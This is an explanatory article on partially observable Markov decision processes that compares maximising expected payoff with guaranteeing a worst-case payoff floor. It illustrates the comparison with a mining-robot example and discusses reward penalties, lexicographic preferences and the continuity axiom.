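# Expected value and worst-case safety constraints in partially observed decision problems

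## Decisions when the state is only partly observed

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes repeated choices without seeing the full state of its world. Researchers have studied the model since the 1960s, and it is now used for tasks such as planning robots' movements and medical treatments. Most researchers look for the policy with the best average result, but that policy can be one that occasionally wrecks the machine and does very well the rest of the time. A designer who cannot accept a wreck has to add a limit, such as a minimum payoff for every possible course of events, or a cap on average damage or on the probability of a wreck. These limits lead to different policies and change how much the agent gains by observing before it acts.

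### The model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the model with a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes rolls too far or turns too much, and a corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner. It never knows for certain where it is, and it has to choose its next move anyway. To write such a problem down as a POMDP, one has to supply:

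- a finite set $S$ of states, each of which settles everything relevant about the world at one moment (where the robot stands, which way it faces);
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a finite set of observations, with probabilities $Z(s',a,o)$, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has just led to $s'$;
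- a reward $R(s,a)$, positive or negative, for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1;
- an initial belief $b_0$, the probability of each state at the start.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If every observation revealed the state exactly, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

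At each step, the agent acts and earns a reward, the state changes randomly, and the agent receives an observation. The agent sees the reward only if the observation includes it. Some papers give each state a single fixed observation. This loses no generality, because the state can include any noise in the observation, as in "at junction 4, with a misleading view".

A run is an endless sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ in which every step has a probability above zero. Its discounted payoff is

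$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 counts as 90 after one step of delay and as 81 after two. Discounting keeps the sum finite. If no single reward exceeds 100 in size, no run's discounted total can exceed $100/(1-0.9) = 1000$. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the average discounted payoff equals the average undiscounted total when the process has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step.

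The agent never sees the states, so it cannot record the full run, but it can record its history, which is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action after every history. A randomised policy instead gives a probability for each action. After identical histories, a policy chooses actions in the same way, even if the true states are very different. This is the limitation that partial observability imposes. Memory reduces it, because a robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike.

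The model makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A sensing action is one the agent takes for the observation it yields, and it usually lowers the reward or causes a delay.

### Beliefs and what they rule out

After each step the agent can work out how probable every state now is. If its belief was $b$, it took action $a$ and it observed $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

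$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $Z$ then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover at the mouth of a cave tunnel that is rocky or clear with equal probability. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. Looking does not move the rocks, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.5 for each state. If the sensor reads "rocky", the rocky state gets $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and the clear state gets $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Dividing the first by their sum gives a belief of 0.8 in rocks. After a second "rocky" reading, the products are $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$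 and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so the belief in rocks rises to $0.64/0.68$, or about 0.941.

Updating the odds is quicker. Each "rocky" reading multiplies the odds on rocks by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so two such readings take them from 1:1 to 4:1 to 16:1. A "clear" reading divides them by 4. This assumes that the errors are independent. If one smear on the lens caused every error, the second reading would add nothing, and an accurate model would have to include the smear in the state.

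Ten agreeing readings bring the odds to about a million to one, but the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability under the belief, still contains both "rocky" and "clear". An observation removes a state from the support only if it could never occur in that state, so a noisy sensor that can give either reading in either state never rules out either one, however many readings the agent takes.

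Moving does not necessarily shrink the support of the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is a recognisable goal while the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that would hit the end of the row stays put. The robot starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east and does not see the goal, so its beliefs in those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the beliefs are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The last square is now the most likely, but the support still contains all three because either move may have gone the wrong way.

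To update the support, the agent only needs to know which transitions and observations are possible. A problem with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ supports, but a continuum of possible beliefs.

### The average payoff and the worst payoff

The expected value of a policy $\pi$ is its average discounted payoff, weighted by probability. Its worst-case value is the lowest discounted payoff (strictly, the infimum) among all the runs that the policy allows:

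$$E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad W(\pi) = \inf_{\text{runs allowed by } \pi}\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t).$$

A policy allows a run if the initial belief gives the run's starting state a probability above zero and every later action and transition also has a probability above zero. Changing these probabilities does not affect $W$ as long as they stay above zero.

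Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, compare a policy that pays 100 or 0 with equal chances and a policy that always pays 20. The gamble has an expected value of 50 and a worst-case value of 0, while the safe policy scores 20 on both. Anyone for whom a payoff below 10 is unacceptable has to take the 20. (The paper's main example, a mining robot, has the same conflict built into a sequence of choices.)

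The cave sensor can be attached to this gamble. Suppose it pays 100 if the tunnel is rocky and 0 if it is clear, and that the agent has already taken some readings, all of them "rocky", at no cost:

| Readings of "rocky" | Belief in "rocky" | Expected value of the gamble | Worst-case value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 94.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 98.5 | 0 |

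The average rises towards 100, but the worst case stays the same and would do so even after a thousand readings. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the general result behind the last column. If two histories leave the agent with the same belief support, the best payoff it can guarantee from then on is the same, even if the probabilities differ.

This insensitivity is useful when the probabilities are guesses. A modeller who puts the chance of a motor failure at 1% when it is really 5% will still get the worst-case value right, even though the expected value will be wrong. The drawback is that the worst-case value can jump when a probability is set to zero. A failure with a chance of one in a billion counts in full, but if the modeller rounds that chance down to zero, the failure is left out of the worst case. The reliability of a worst-case value therefore depends on the modeller's list of what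 can happen.

### In every run, or with probability one

A guarantee that a robot will reach its goal can be sure or almost sure. A sure guarantee holds in every possible run, while an almost-sure guarantee holds with probability one, so it can fail in some runs, provided their total probability is zero.

Repeated coin tosses show the difference between an event that happens almost surely and one that happens surely. If we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, the chance of heads within $n$ tosses is $1 - 1/2^n$. This tends to 1 as $n$ grows, so heads comes up almost surely. It does not come up surely, because every toss can land tails, and an endless run of tails is therefore possible even though its probability is zero.

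Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, use a chain of this kind to explain why contingent planning and almost-sure planning can give opposite answers to what looks like the same question. Contingent planning requires every run to reach the goal, so it in effect treats chance as an opponent who can choose tails forever. Almost-sure planning requires only that the goal be reached with probability 1, and an outcome that keeps getting the same positive probability will almost surely occur eventually. Neither approach depends on the exact odds, since a coin that lands heads one time in three will still almost surely land heads eventually, though it might never do so. Belief supports are therefore enough to decide almost-sure questions as well, and *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020)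 bases its method on this fact.

The difference between meeting a goal with probability one and meeting it on every possible run matters for goals without a deadline. It disappears when the goal is to avoid unsafe states. Any run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a probability above zero, so if even one possible run is unsafe, the probability of failure is above zero. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) notes the same equivalence for teams that must stay within a set of safe states against an opponent.

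A payoff floor is a number below which no possible run's discounted payoff may fall. As with a requirement to avoid bad states, a policy that meets the floor almost surely also meets it surely, provided rewards are bounded. If a run ends below the floor, then after some finite number of steps no continuation could have raised its payoff to the floor, and those steps have positive probability. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed until the first head, which pays 100, halved once for every tail before it, and the floor is 1. Endless tails pays 0 and has probability zero, but the floor is already out of reach after seven tails, when the prize is at most $100/128$, about 0.78. Seven tails in a row have probability 1/128, so the floor is broken with positive probability.

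### Why the belief is enough for the average

Histories grow without end, so a policy with a separate entry for each would be unmanageable. An agent maximising expected value can discard the history and keep only the belief. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) traces this use of the belief as a summary of the history to Åström's work of 1965. Chatterjee and colleagues credit E. J. Sondik's 1971 thesis with the result that some deterministic policy based only on the belief attains the best possible expected value.

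The reasoning is short. Take an agent at step $t$ with belief $b$ and some plan for the rest of the run. Let $V(s)$ be the average discounted payoff of that plan if the true state is now $s$. Seen from the start, the expected payoff is

$$(\text{expected payoff already collected}) + \gamma^t \sum_s b(s)\,V(s).$$

The first term and the factor $\gamma^t$ are the same for every plan, so neither affects which plan is best. The remaining sum depends on the history only through the belief $b$. In the cave, the readings "rocky" and "rocky, clear, rocky" both lead to a belief of 0.8, so the same continuation is best after either. Randomising cannot help, because a lottery over plans averages their values, and an average never exceeds the largest value. Under a payoff floor, the first term can affect which plan is best, because the amount a run has already earned determines how much more it needs.

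One can therefore treat the problem as a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs, with $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$ as the reward for action $a$. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the agent oddly seems to be rewarded just for believing it is in a good state. This is not a problem if the model is correct, because the beliefs then match the true frequencies of the states. If the model is wrong, they may not match, and the agent may well pursue a reward that it expects but will not receive.

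### How hard exact planning is

Replacing histories with beliefs simplifies the problem, but it is still hard to solve. A plan for several steps consists of a first action and a shorter plan for each possible observation. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step, 2,187 three-step and 14,348,907 four-step. Algorithms discard most of these early, because a plan that is not the best at any belief is useless. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues found in 1998 that their exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

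There is probably no efficient algorithm for solving partially observed decision problems in general. When the state is fully observed, dynamic programming takes on the order of $K^4$ operations to solve a problem with at most $K$ states, actions and steps, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. The paper also concludes that an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even with unlimited computation in advance.

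When the horizon is infinite, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy's expected discounted payoff exceeds a given number, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. That result concerns exact comparison, and an approximate answer can always be computed in principle. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) explains that the contribution of late rewards shrinks geometrically, so a planner can cut the problem off at a finite horizon and bound the error. With rewards of at most 100 in size and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 66 changes a policy's expected value by less than 1. Four steps already allow 14 million plans, and 66 steps allow far more, so practical planners search only a small part of the possibilities.

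## When the best policy on average breaks a guaranteed minimum

The main example in Chatterjee and colleagues is a mining robot that does best on average by guessing. It has to extract ore that is either type 1 or type 2. The two look alike, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.9 in type 1 and 0.1 in type 2. Mined ore pays 100 once, and the discount factor is 1/2, so every step of delay halves the payoff. The robot has four actions:

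- Type-1 mining succeeds on type 1 ore and fails for good on type 2.
- Type-2 mining succeeds on type 2 ore and fails for good on type 1.
- Safe mode works on either type with probability 0.6. If it fails, nothing changes and the robot can try again.
- The sensor identifies the type without error, but using it takes one step.

The reward arrives one step after successful mining, so even an immediate success yields only 50. If the robot picks the wrong type-specific mode, the run yields 0.

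### What each policy pays

Once the robot has used the sensor, it knows the type and should mine in the matching mode. A failed attempt in safe mode leaves its belief at 0.9 to 0.1, because safe mode fails equally often on both types. Every deterministic policy worth considering therefore starts with some number of attempts in safe mode, which may be zero or unlimited. If the number is finite and every attempt fails, the robot then either uses the sensor or guesses the type and mines in the matching mode.

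Type-1 mining at once pays 50 with probability 0.9, which averages 45. Sensing first delays the reward to the second step and pays 25 whatever the type. For the policies that begin in safe mode, suppose that the plan the robot will fall back on is worth $V$ when it starts from scratch. One attempt in safe mode before that plan succeeds with probability 0.6 and pays 50. It fails with probability 0.4, and the delay then halves the value of the fallback. The whole is worth

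$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times \tfrac12 \times V = 30 + 0.2V.$$

With sensing as the fallback, $V$ is 25, so one attempt in safe mode raises the average to 35, a second raises it to 37 and a third to 37.4. After $k$ attempts the formula gives $37.5 - 12.5/5^k$. The limit, 37.5, is the value of using safe mode forever.

The worst-case payoff, by contrast, falls as $k$ grows. If all $k$ attempts fail, using the sensor and then the correct mining mode still yields the ore, but only after $k+2$ steps, so the payoff is $100/2^{k+2}$. Using safe mode forever has a worst-case value of 0, because every attempt can fail.

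| Policy | Expected value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 mining at once | 45 | 0 |
| Safe mode once, then type-1 mining | 39 | 0 |
| Safe mode forever | 37.5 | 0 |
| Safe mode three times, then sense | 37.4 | 3.125 |
| Safe mode twice, then sense | 37 | 6.25 |
| Safe mode once, then sense | 35 | 12.5 |
| Sense first | 25 | 25 |
| Type-2 mining at once | 5 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average mines for type 1 immediately, without using the sensor, and gets nothing in one run out of ten. Sensing is always worth 25, less than the 37.5 from safe mode, so the robot has a reason to sense only if it must guarantee a minimum.

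### The best policy for each floor

Suppose the designer sets a floor of 5. That excludes both kinds of type-specific guess, since either can yield 0, and also excludes staying in safe mode forever. The robot can still meet the floor by sensing after $k$ failures if $100/2^{k+2}$ is at least 5, so $k$ can be 0, 1 or 2. The average rises with $k$, so the best choice is to try safe mode twice and use the sensor if both attempts fail, which has an expected value of 37 and a worst case of 6.25.

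The same reasoning applies to any positive floor that the robot can meet. Adding a safe-mode attempt to a plan that ends in sensing always improves the plan's average, so the robot should keep trying safe mode until one more failure would make the floor impossible to meet.

| Payoff floor | Best policy | Expected value | Loss compared with 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Type-1 mining at once | 45 | 0 |
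| Above 3.125, up to 6.25 | Safe mode twice, then sense | 37 | 8 |
| Above 6.25, up to 12.5 | Safe mode once, then sense | 35 | 10 |
| Above 12.5, up to 25 | Sense first | 25 | 20 |
| Above 25 | None | – | – |

Randomising does not help here either, because every policy that the robot might draw by lot has to meet the floor by itself.

With a payoff floor of 5, the robot tries safe mode again after one failure but senses after two, even though its belief is the same both times. Chatterjee and colleagues use this example to prove that an agent with a floor needs more than its belief to choose its actions. Their algorithm also tracks how much more payoff the agent needs to reach the floor.

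### The price of the guarantee

Even a floor of 0.01 excludes type-1 mining at once and lowers the average from 45 to just under 37.5. Raising the floor to 6.25 lowers the average by only another 0.5, and going on to 12.5 reduces it by 2 more. The last step, from 12.5 to 25, lowers the average by 10 because the robot has to give up safe mode altogether. A designer who wants some guarantee here might as well choose a floor of 6.25, and probably 12.5.

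Chatterjee and colleagues also simulated the robot with their planning algorithm, and the results roughly confirmed these steps. The average payoff was about 44.7 with a floor of 0, stayed around 36 for floors between 1 and 12, and fell to 25 for floors above 12.5. The curve has a different shape in other problems. In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot collects rock samples using an imprecise sensor, the average stayed near 15.7 for floors up to 6 and dropped to 11.3 above 6.5. For a robot in a hallway with traps that spin it round, the average declined steadily, from about 7,137 with no effective floor to about 6,161 with a floor of 5,150, a drop of about 14%.

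Guaranteeing a minimum can lower expected value more as the danger becomes less likely, because the gamble it rules out gets better. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of type 2 ore. Type-1 mining at once is worth $50(1-\varepsilon)$ on average. The best policy for a floor of 5 is worth 37 for every $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1, since neither safe mode nor the sensor depends on the type. When $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, type-1 mining at once is the best policy on average, so the guarantee lowers expected value by $13 - 50\varepsilon$. The loss is 8 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 12.5 at 0.01, and almost 13 at one in a million.

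When the belief is between 0.25 and 0.75, staying in safe mode forever has the best average. Meeting the guarantee then lowers the average by only 0.5, but for every belief that leaves both types possible, the policy with the best average still has a worst case of 0 and so breaks the guarantee.

### Penalising failure

Designers often try to get safe behaviour from an expected-value planner by attaching a large negative reward to failure. In this example, the penalty prevents failure but does not secure the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the designer subtracts $P$ from the payoff of any run in which the robot mines in the wrong mode. Immediate type-1 mining is then worth $45 - 0.1P$, which falls below 37.5 when $P$ exceeds 75. The robot then switches to safe mode forever, where it can never incur the penalty. Its worst-case value is still 0, and increasing $P$ further does not change that.

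Always using safe mode misses the floor of 5 if just four attempts in a row fail, because at most 3.125 is then left to be won. This happens with probability $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%. The robot has avoided the failure state but has let the ore lose its value. That may be fine if the designer cares only about avoiding the failure state, but a payoff floor also covers losses from delay, which don't correspond to any single bad state.

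The designer could instead charge a penalty $M$ to every run whose total comes to less than 5. To find out how large $M$ must be, consider the robot after two failures in safe mode. If it senses now, it gets 6.25 for certain. The main temptation is to try safe mode a third time and, if that fails too, to gamble on type 1. The third attempt pays 12.5 with probability 0.6. The gamble pays 6.25 with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, and with probability 0.04 the robot gets nothing and incurs the penalty. The average is

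$$0.6 \times 12.5 + 0.36 \times 6.25 - 0.04M = 9.75 - 0.04M,$$

which is less than 6.25 only if $M$ exceeds 87.5. To deter the robot from guessing type 1 at the very start, $M$ has to exceed only 80. With a penalty of 85, the robot therefore begins cautiously and gambles after three failures, which breaks the floor in 0.64% of runs. Above 87.5 it follows the policy that is best under the floor.

So a finite penalty can reproduce the right policy in this case, but the designer has to know how large to make it. When type 2 is rarer than about 8%, the hardest gamble to deter is the immediate one. It is worth $50(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon M$, and it falls below 37 only when

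$$M > \frac{13}{\varepsilon} - 50.$$

| Probability of type 2 ore | Penalty needed to enforce a floor of 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5 |
| 0.05 | 210 |
| 0.01 | 1,250 |
| 0.001 | 12,950 |
| 0.000001 | about 13 million |

Even a penalty of 1,000, against a reward of 100, fails if less than about 1.2% of the ore is type 2. Applying the hard floor doesn't require an estimate of how common type 2 is, only knowledge of whether it is possible.

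In any problem with a finite horizon, some finite penalty $M$ is enough, provided that the floor is attainable. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, and each one that breaks the floor does so with some positive probability. To outweigh what such a policy gains on average by breaking the floor, $M$ must exceed that gain divided by the probability of a breach. Any $M$ above the largest of these ratios therefore makes every such policy worse on average than the best policy that keeps the floor. This is of limited practical help, though, because finding a large enough $M$ requires knowing the probability of the rarest breach.

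### When a large penalty is reliable

The problem is much easier when the current state and action fully determine the next state. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study such systems in *Safe Value Functions* and ask when penalizing failure states leads to controllers that are both safe and as good as safety permits. They start from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A system outside this set may not have failed yet, but it eventually will under any controller.

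If the system always fails within $T$ steps of leaving the kernel, every penalty above the following threshold is sufficient:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{U}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_U$ is the largest one-step reward outside the kernel, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward for an action that leads to a state outside it, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the smallest reward for an action that leads to a state inside it, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value the best safe controller attains from any state in the kernel. The bracket bounds what the agent could gain by failing. The multiplier in front of it offsets discounting, since the penalty arrives up to $T$ steps after the decision that causes the failure. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a delay of ten steps, the multiplier is 1,024. A larger penalty does no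 harm in theory, because a safe controller never incurs it.

The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the task's rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite received a reward only at its target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When it also received rewards for being near the right height, including at speeds from which it could no longer be saved, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward. A design that subtracted reward for high speed and fuel use needed a penalty of 136.

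The formula of Massiani and colleagues has no counterpart of $\varepsilon$ because, in a deterministic system, a controller that leaves the kernel is certain to fail and incur the full penalty. The mining robot's guess incurs the penalty only one time in ten, so the expected penalty is a tenth of the full amount. Massiani and colleagues do not settle the case of random dynamics. They expect their result to hold if there is a region where a controller can keep the system safe against every possible disturbance. If no such region exists, they expect penalties to harm performance.

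They also show that penalties are unreliable when the designer allows a little risk. In their example, an agent can stay put and get no reward, or take a reward and then fail. The best policy within the permitted risk is to take the reward with probability 0.1. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the reward, and if it is above 10, the agent never does. At exactly 10, all probabilities are equally good for the agent, including those that break the limit, so no penalty makes 0.1 the only best choice.

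There is still a practical case for penalties. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints in simulated safety tasks and outperformed an algorithm built for constrained learning. But very large penalties can make a learning agent explore poorly and cause numerical problems, so choosing a huge penalty is risky even where the theorem applies.

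### Why an ordinary reward cannot rank policies by a floor

Another drawback of the penalty on totals under 5 is that it depends on the whole run, whereas the reward in a POMDP depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, when the agent sees the state, no such reward can reproduce an increasing function of a run's discounted total unless the function only rescales the total or adds a constant. This result applies to the penalty, which subtracts $M$ only from low totals.

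The mining robot's best policy under a floor of 5 uses safe mode after one failure and the sensor after two, even though the robot's belief is the same both times. A reward on states and actions makes the value of each action depend only on the belief. If both actions are best at that belief, they are tied, and the robot has no reason to switch after the second failure. No such reward can therefore make this policy the only best one. The designer has to add something to the state, such as the number of steps taken so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, recommend the same change for other goals that depend on what has already happened in a run.

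Even with the larger state, ranking policies by penalised average puts the right policy first but can misorder the rest. Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and a robot follows the best policy under the floor, except that one time in a million it starts by guessing type 1. It breaks the floor with probability one in ten million, and its penalised average is just below 37. Using safe mode once and then sensing always meets the floor but scores only 35. The penalty therefore ranks a policy that can break the floor above one that cannot. The same happens for any larger $M$ if the chance of guessing is small enough.

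Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of policies below the best one also matters, because planners and learning algorithms seldom find the optimum in complicated problems. They prove that an ordinary reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it cannot express a strict order of priority or a rule to maximise one quantity provided that another reaches a minimum.

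### The continuity axiom

This difficulty goes back to the foundations of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the average of some utility number if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity). If it prefers one lottery to another, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of the same third lottery into both (independence). The fourth axiom is continuity: if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, there is a probability $p$ for which

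$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B,$$

where $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent.

Let $A$ be a certain payoff of 50, $B$ a certain 25 and $C$ a certain 0, and suppose a gamble yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. An agent that maximises the average payoff is indifferent between the gamble and $B$ at $p = 0.5$. An agent with an absolute floor of 5 rejects the gamble for every $p$ below 1, since it might pay 0. At $p = 1$ the gamble pays 50 for certain, so the agent prefers it to $B$. No value of $p$ makes this agent indifferent, so its preferences violate continuity.

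A finite penalty leaves continuity intact. With a penalty of $M$ on totals under 5, the agent is indifferent when

$$1 - p = \frac{25}{50+M}.$$

If the penalty $M$ for breaking the guaranteed minimum is 1,000, an agent that maximizes expected value will accept up to about a 2.4% risk of a payoff of 0 for the chance to double 25 to 50. If $M$ is a million, it will accept a risk of up to about 1 in 40,000. Choosing $M$ therefore sets the largest acceptable risk, but no finite $M$ can set that risk to zero, as an absolute floor does.

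### Ranking by priority

An agent that gives up continuity can keep the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that its preferences then correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority, and Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a simpler derivation. The agent compares two lotteries by their average on the first utility and uses the second only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by their first letter and then by their second.

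Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply this to safety. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among safe lotteries are continuous and the other three axioms hold for all lotteries, then lotteries are ranked by their probability of safety, with ties broken by the expected utility of the safe outcomes. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a related theorem for preferences that are continuous on only part of the range of outcomes.

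No single score can replace these two numbers. Suppose one ranked all lotteries correctly. For each probability of safety, we can choose two lotteries with that probability, one better than the other, and their scores mark the ends of an interval. Intervals for different probabilities cannot overlap, because a safer lottery always scores higher. Each interval therefore contains a different fraction. But there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the score cannot exist.

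For the mining robot with a floor of 5, let "safe" mean a total of at least 5. A lexicographic agent then chooses safe mode twice followed by sensing, as the floor requires. The two approaches differ when no policy can guarantee the floor. With a floor of 30, a planner with a hard limit reports that the problem has no solution, while a lexicographic agent maximizes the probability of getting at least 30. Only an immediate success yields that much, so the agent mines for type 1 at once, with a 90% chance of reaching 30 and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Raising the floor to 30 out of caution would therefore make the agent take the gamble that a floor of 25 prevents.

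A hard limit needs an extra rule to rank the policies it forbids. The obvious rule is to place every acceptable lottery above every unacceptable one and otherwise rank by average. With a floor of 5, an agent using this rule prefers a certain 25 to a 90% chance of 50. If each option is then replaced by a payoff of 0 half the time, both become unacceptable, their averages are 12.5 and 22.5, and the agent prefers the gamble. This reversal violates independence, and the rule also violates continuity. Bowling and colleagues find that limits on averages violate both axioms too. In their case, mixing in a third lottery can make both options acceptable and so reverse the preference. The lexicographic agent keeps independence, since mixing lowers the probability of safety for both options in the same proportion.

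A floor on a run's total also conflicts with an axiom that Shakerinava and colleagues call memorylessness, under which past events do not affect preferences about the future. At the start, a floor of 5 allows a robot to try safe mode once more before sensing. After two failures it does not, because the time lost counts against the same total. Recording the elapsed time in the state solves this problem too, but it does not restore continuity.

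### Whether an agent should accept continuity

The usual argument against continuity is that hardly anyone would say they would accept some chance of death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. This suggests that people's stated refusal is a poor guide to what they will do, but it does not show that refusing would be irrational. Stefánsson makes this point in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* and adds that people crossing the street may not think of the danger at all.

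Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to show that violating continuity is a mistake by the agent's own standards. An agent who will not accept any risk of sudden death to get two candy bars instead of one will pay a fixed amount to remove such a risk, however small it is. An exploiter can collect that payment with only a minute chance of having to deliver anything in return. A payoff floor has the same consequence. An agent with a floor of 5 would give up a ticket that pays 50, with a one-in-a-billion chance of paying 0 instead, to get a certain 5.

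That is hard to defend if payoffs are just amounts of money. But Gustafsson acknowledges that the argument is weaker than a true money pump, in which the agent is certain to end up worse off. Some agents that violate continuity but satisfy the other axioms can never be led into a sure loss. So he has to rely on a principle against coming arbitrarily close to exploitation, which he finds compelling, though perhaps less so than the ordinary principle against exploitation. He also grants that the payment might make sense for someone to whom death is infinitely worse than missing a candy bar. But that person should be willing to pay any finite amount for the smallest reduction in the risk of death, which he calls fanatical.

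Stefánsson's argument concerns agents who, when no risk is involved, want more of some continuous quantity such as income. Stefánsson arranges the possible outcomes in small steps from worst to best. Most opponents of continuity would accept it for neighbouring outcomes. For example, they would give up a certain 21 for a gamble with a high enough chance of 22 and a small chance of 20. They would presumably also agree that slightly lowering the probability of the bad outcome can make up for worsening it from 20 to 19. Repeating this step lowers the bad outcome to 18, to 17 and finally to 0, while its probability shrinks but never reaches zero. The agent has then accepted a gamble between 22 and 0 in place of a certain 21, which is the trade it wanted to refuse.

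An agent with transitive preferences can stop the slide only by denying one of the steps. Stefánsson shows that this position is consistent if the trade-offs stop at a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic. A payoff floor is such a threshold, and whether it is reasonable depends on what happens there. If the robot's owner goes bankrupt on any return below 5, then 4.99 and 5.00 are different in kind. If nothing special happens at 5, an agent that keeps the floor gives up any gain in the average to avoid falling one cent short.

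Even when the best policy on average does break a guaranteed minimum, treating that minimum as absolute may not be justified. Stefánsson considers it too extreme to reject every chance of catastrophe however large the gain, as an absolute minimum would require. He describes an intermediate view on which an agent may risk catastrophe for a sufficiently large improvement but never for a marginal one. Shakerinava and colleagues favour lexicographic objectives for some safety problems, including keeping an AI system confined to a sandbox, but concede that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

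A designer can also impose a floor without rejecting continuity, because the probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the mining robot's belief of 0.1 in type 2 came from a poor survey and the true frequency is 0.4. Immediate type-1 mining then averages 30, while safe mode twice followed by sensing still averages 37 and never yields less than 6.25. The cautious policy has the higher average whenever type 2 makes up more than 26% of the ore. The designer has to judge whether the survey is unreliable enough to justify giving up the 8 points that type-1 mining would gain on average if the stated belief were correct.

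## Policies that hold in every possible outcome

The mining robot has so few sensible policies that we could list them all. In a larger problem, the planner needs to test at each step which actions still let it guarantee the payoff floor. Chatterjee and colleagues derive such a test. Their method, guaranteed payoff optimisation, first finds the actions that pass the test after each history. It then searches for the policy with the highest average payoff among those that use only these actions.

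### What the agent still needs

Suppose the floor is $t$, and after $n$ steps the agent has collected a discounted payoff of $D$. Let $F$ be the payoff of the rest of the run, discounted as if the run started now. It arrives $n$ steps late, so the total is $D + \gamma^n F$, which reaches the floor if $F$ is at least

$$\rho = \frac{t-D}{\gamma^n}.$$

With a floor of 12, the robot's remaining requirement starts at 12. A failed attempt in safe mode earns nothing and uses up a step, so the requirement doubles to 24. A second failure would double it to 48.

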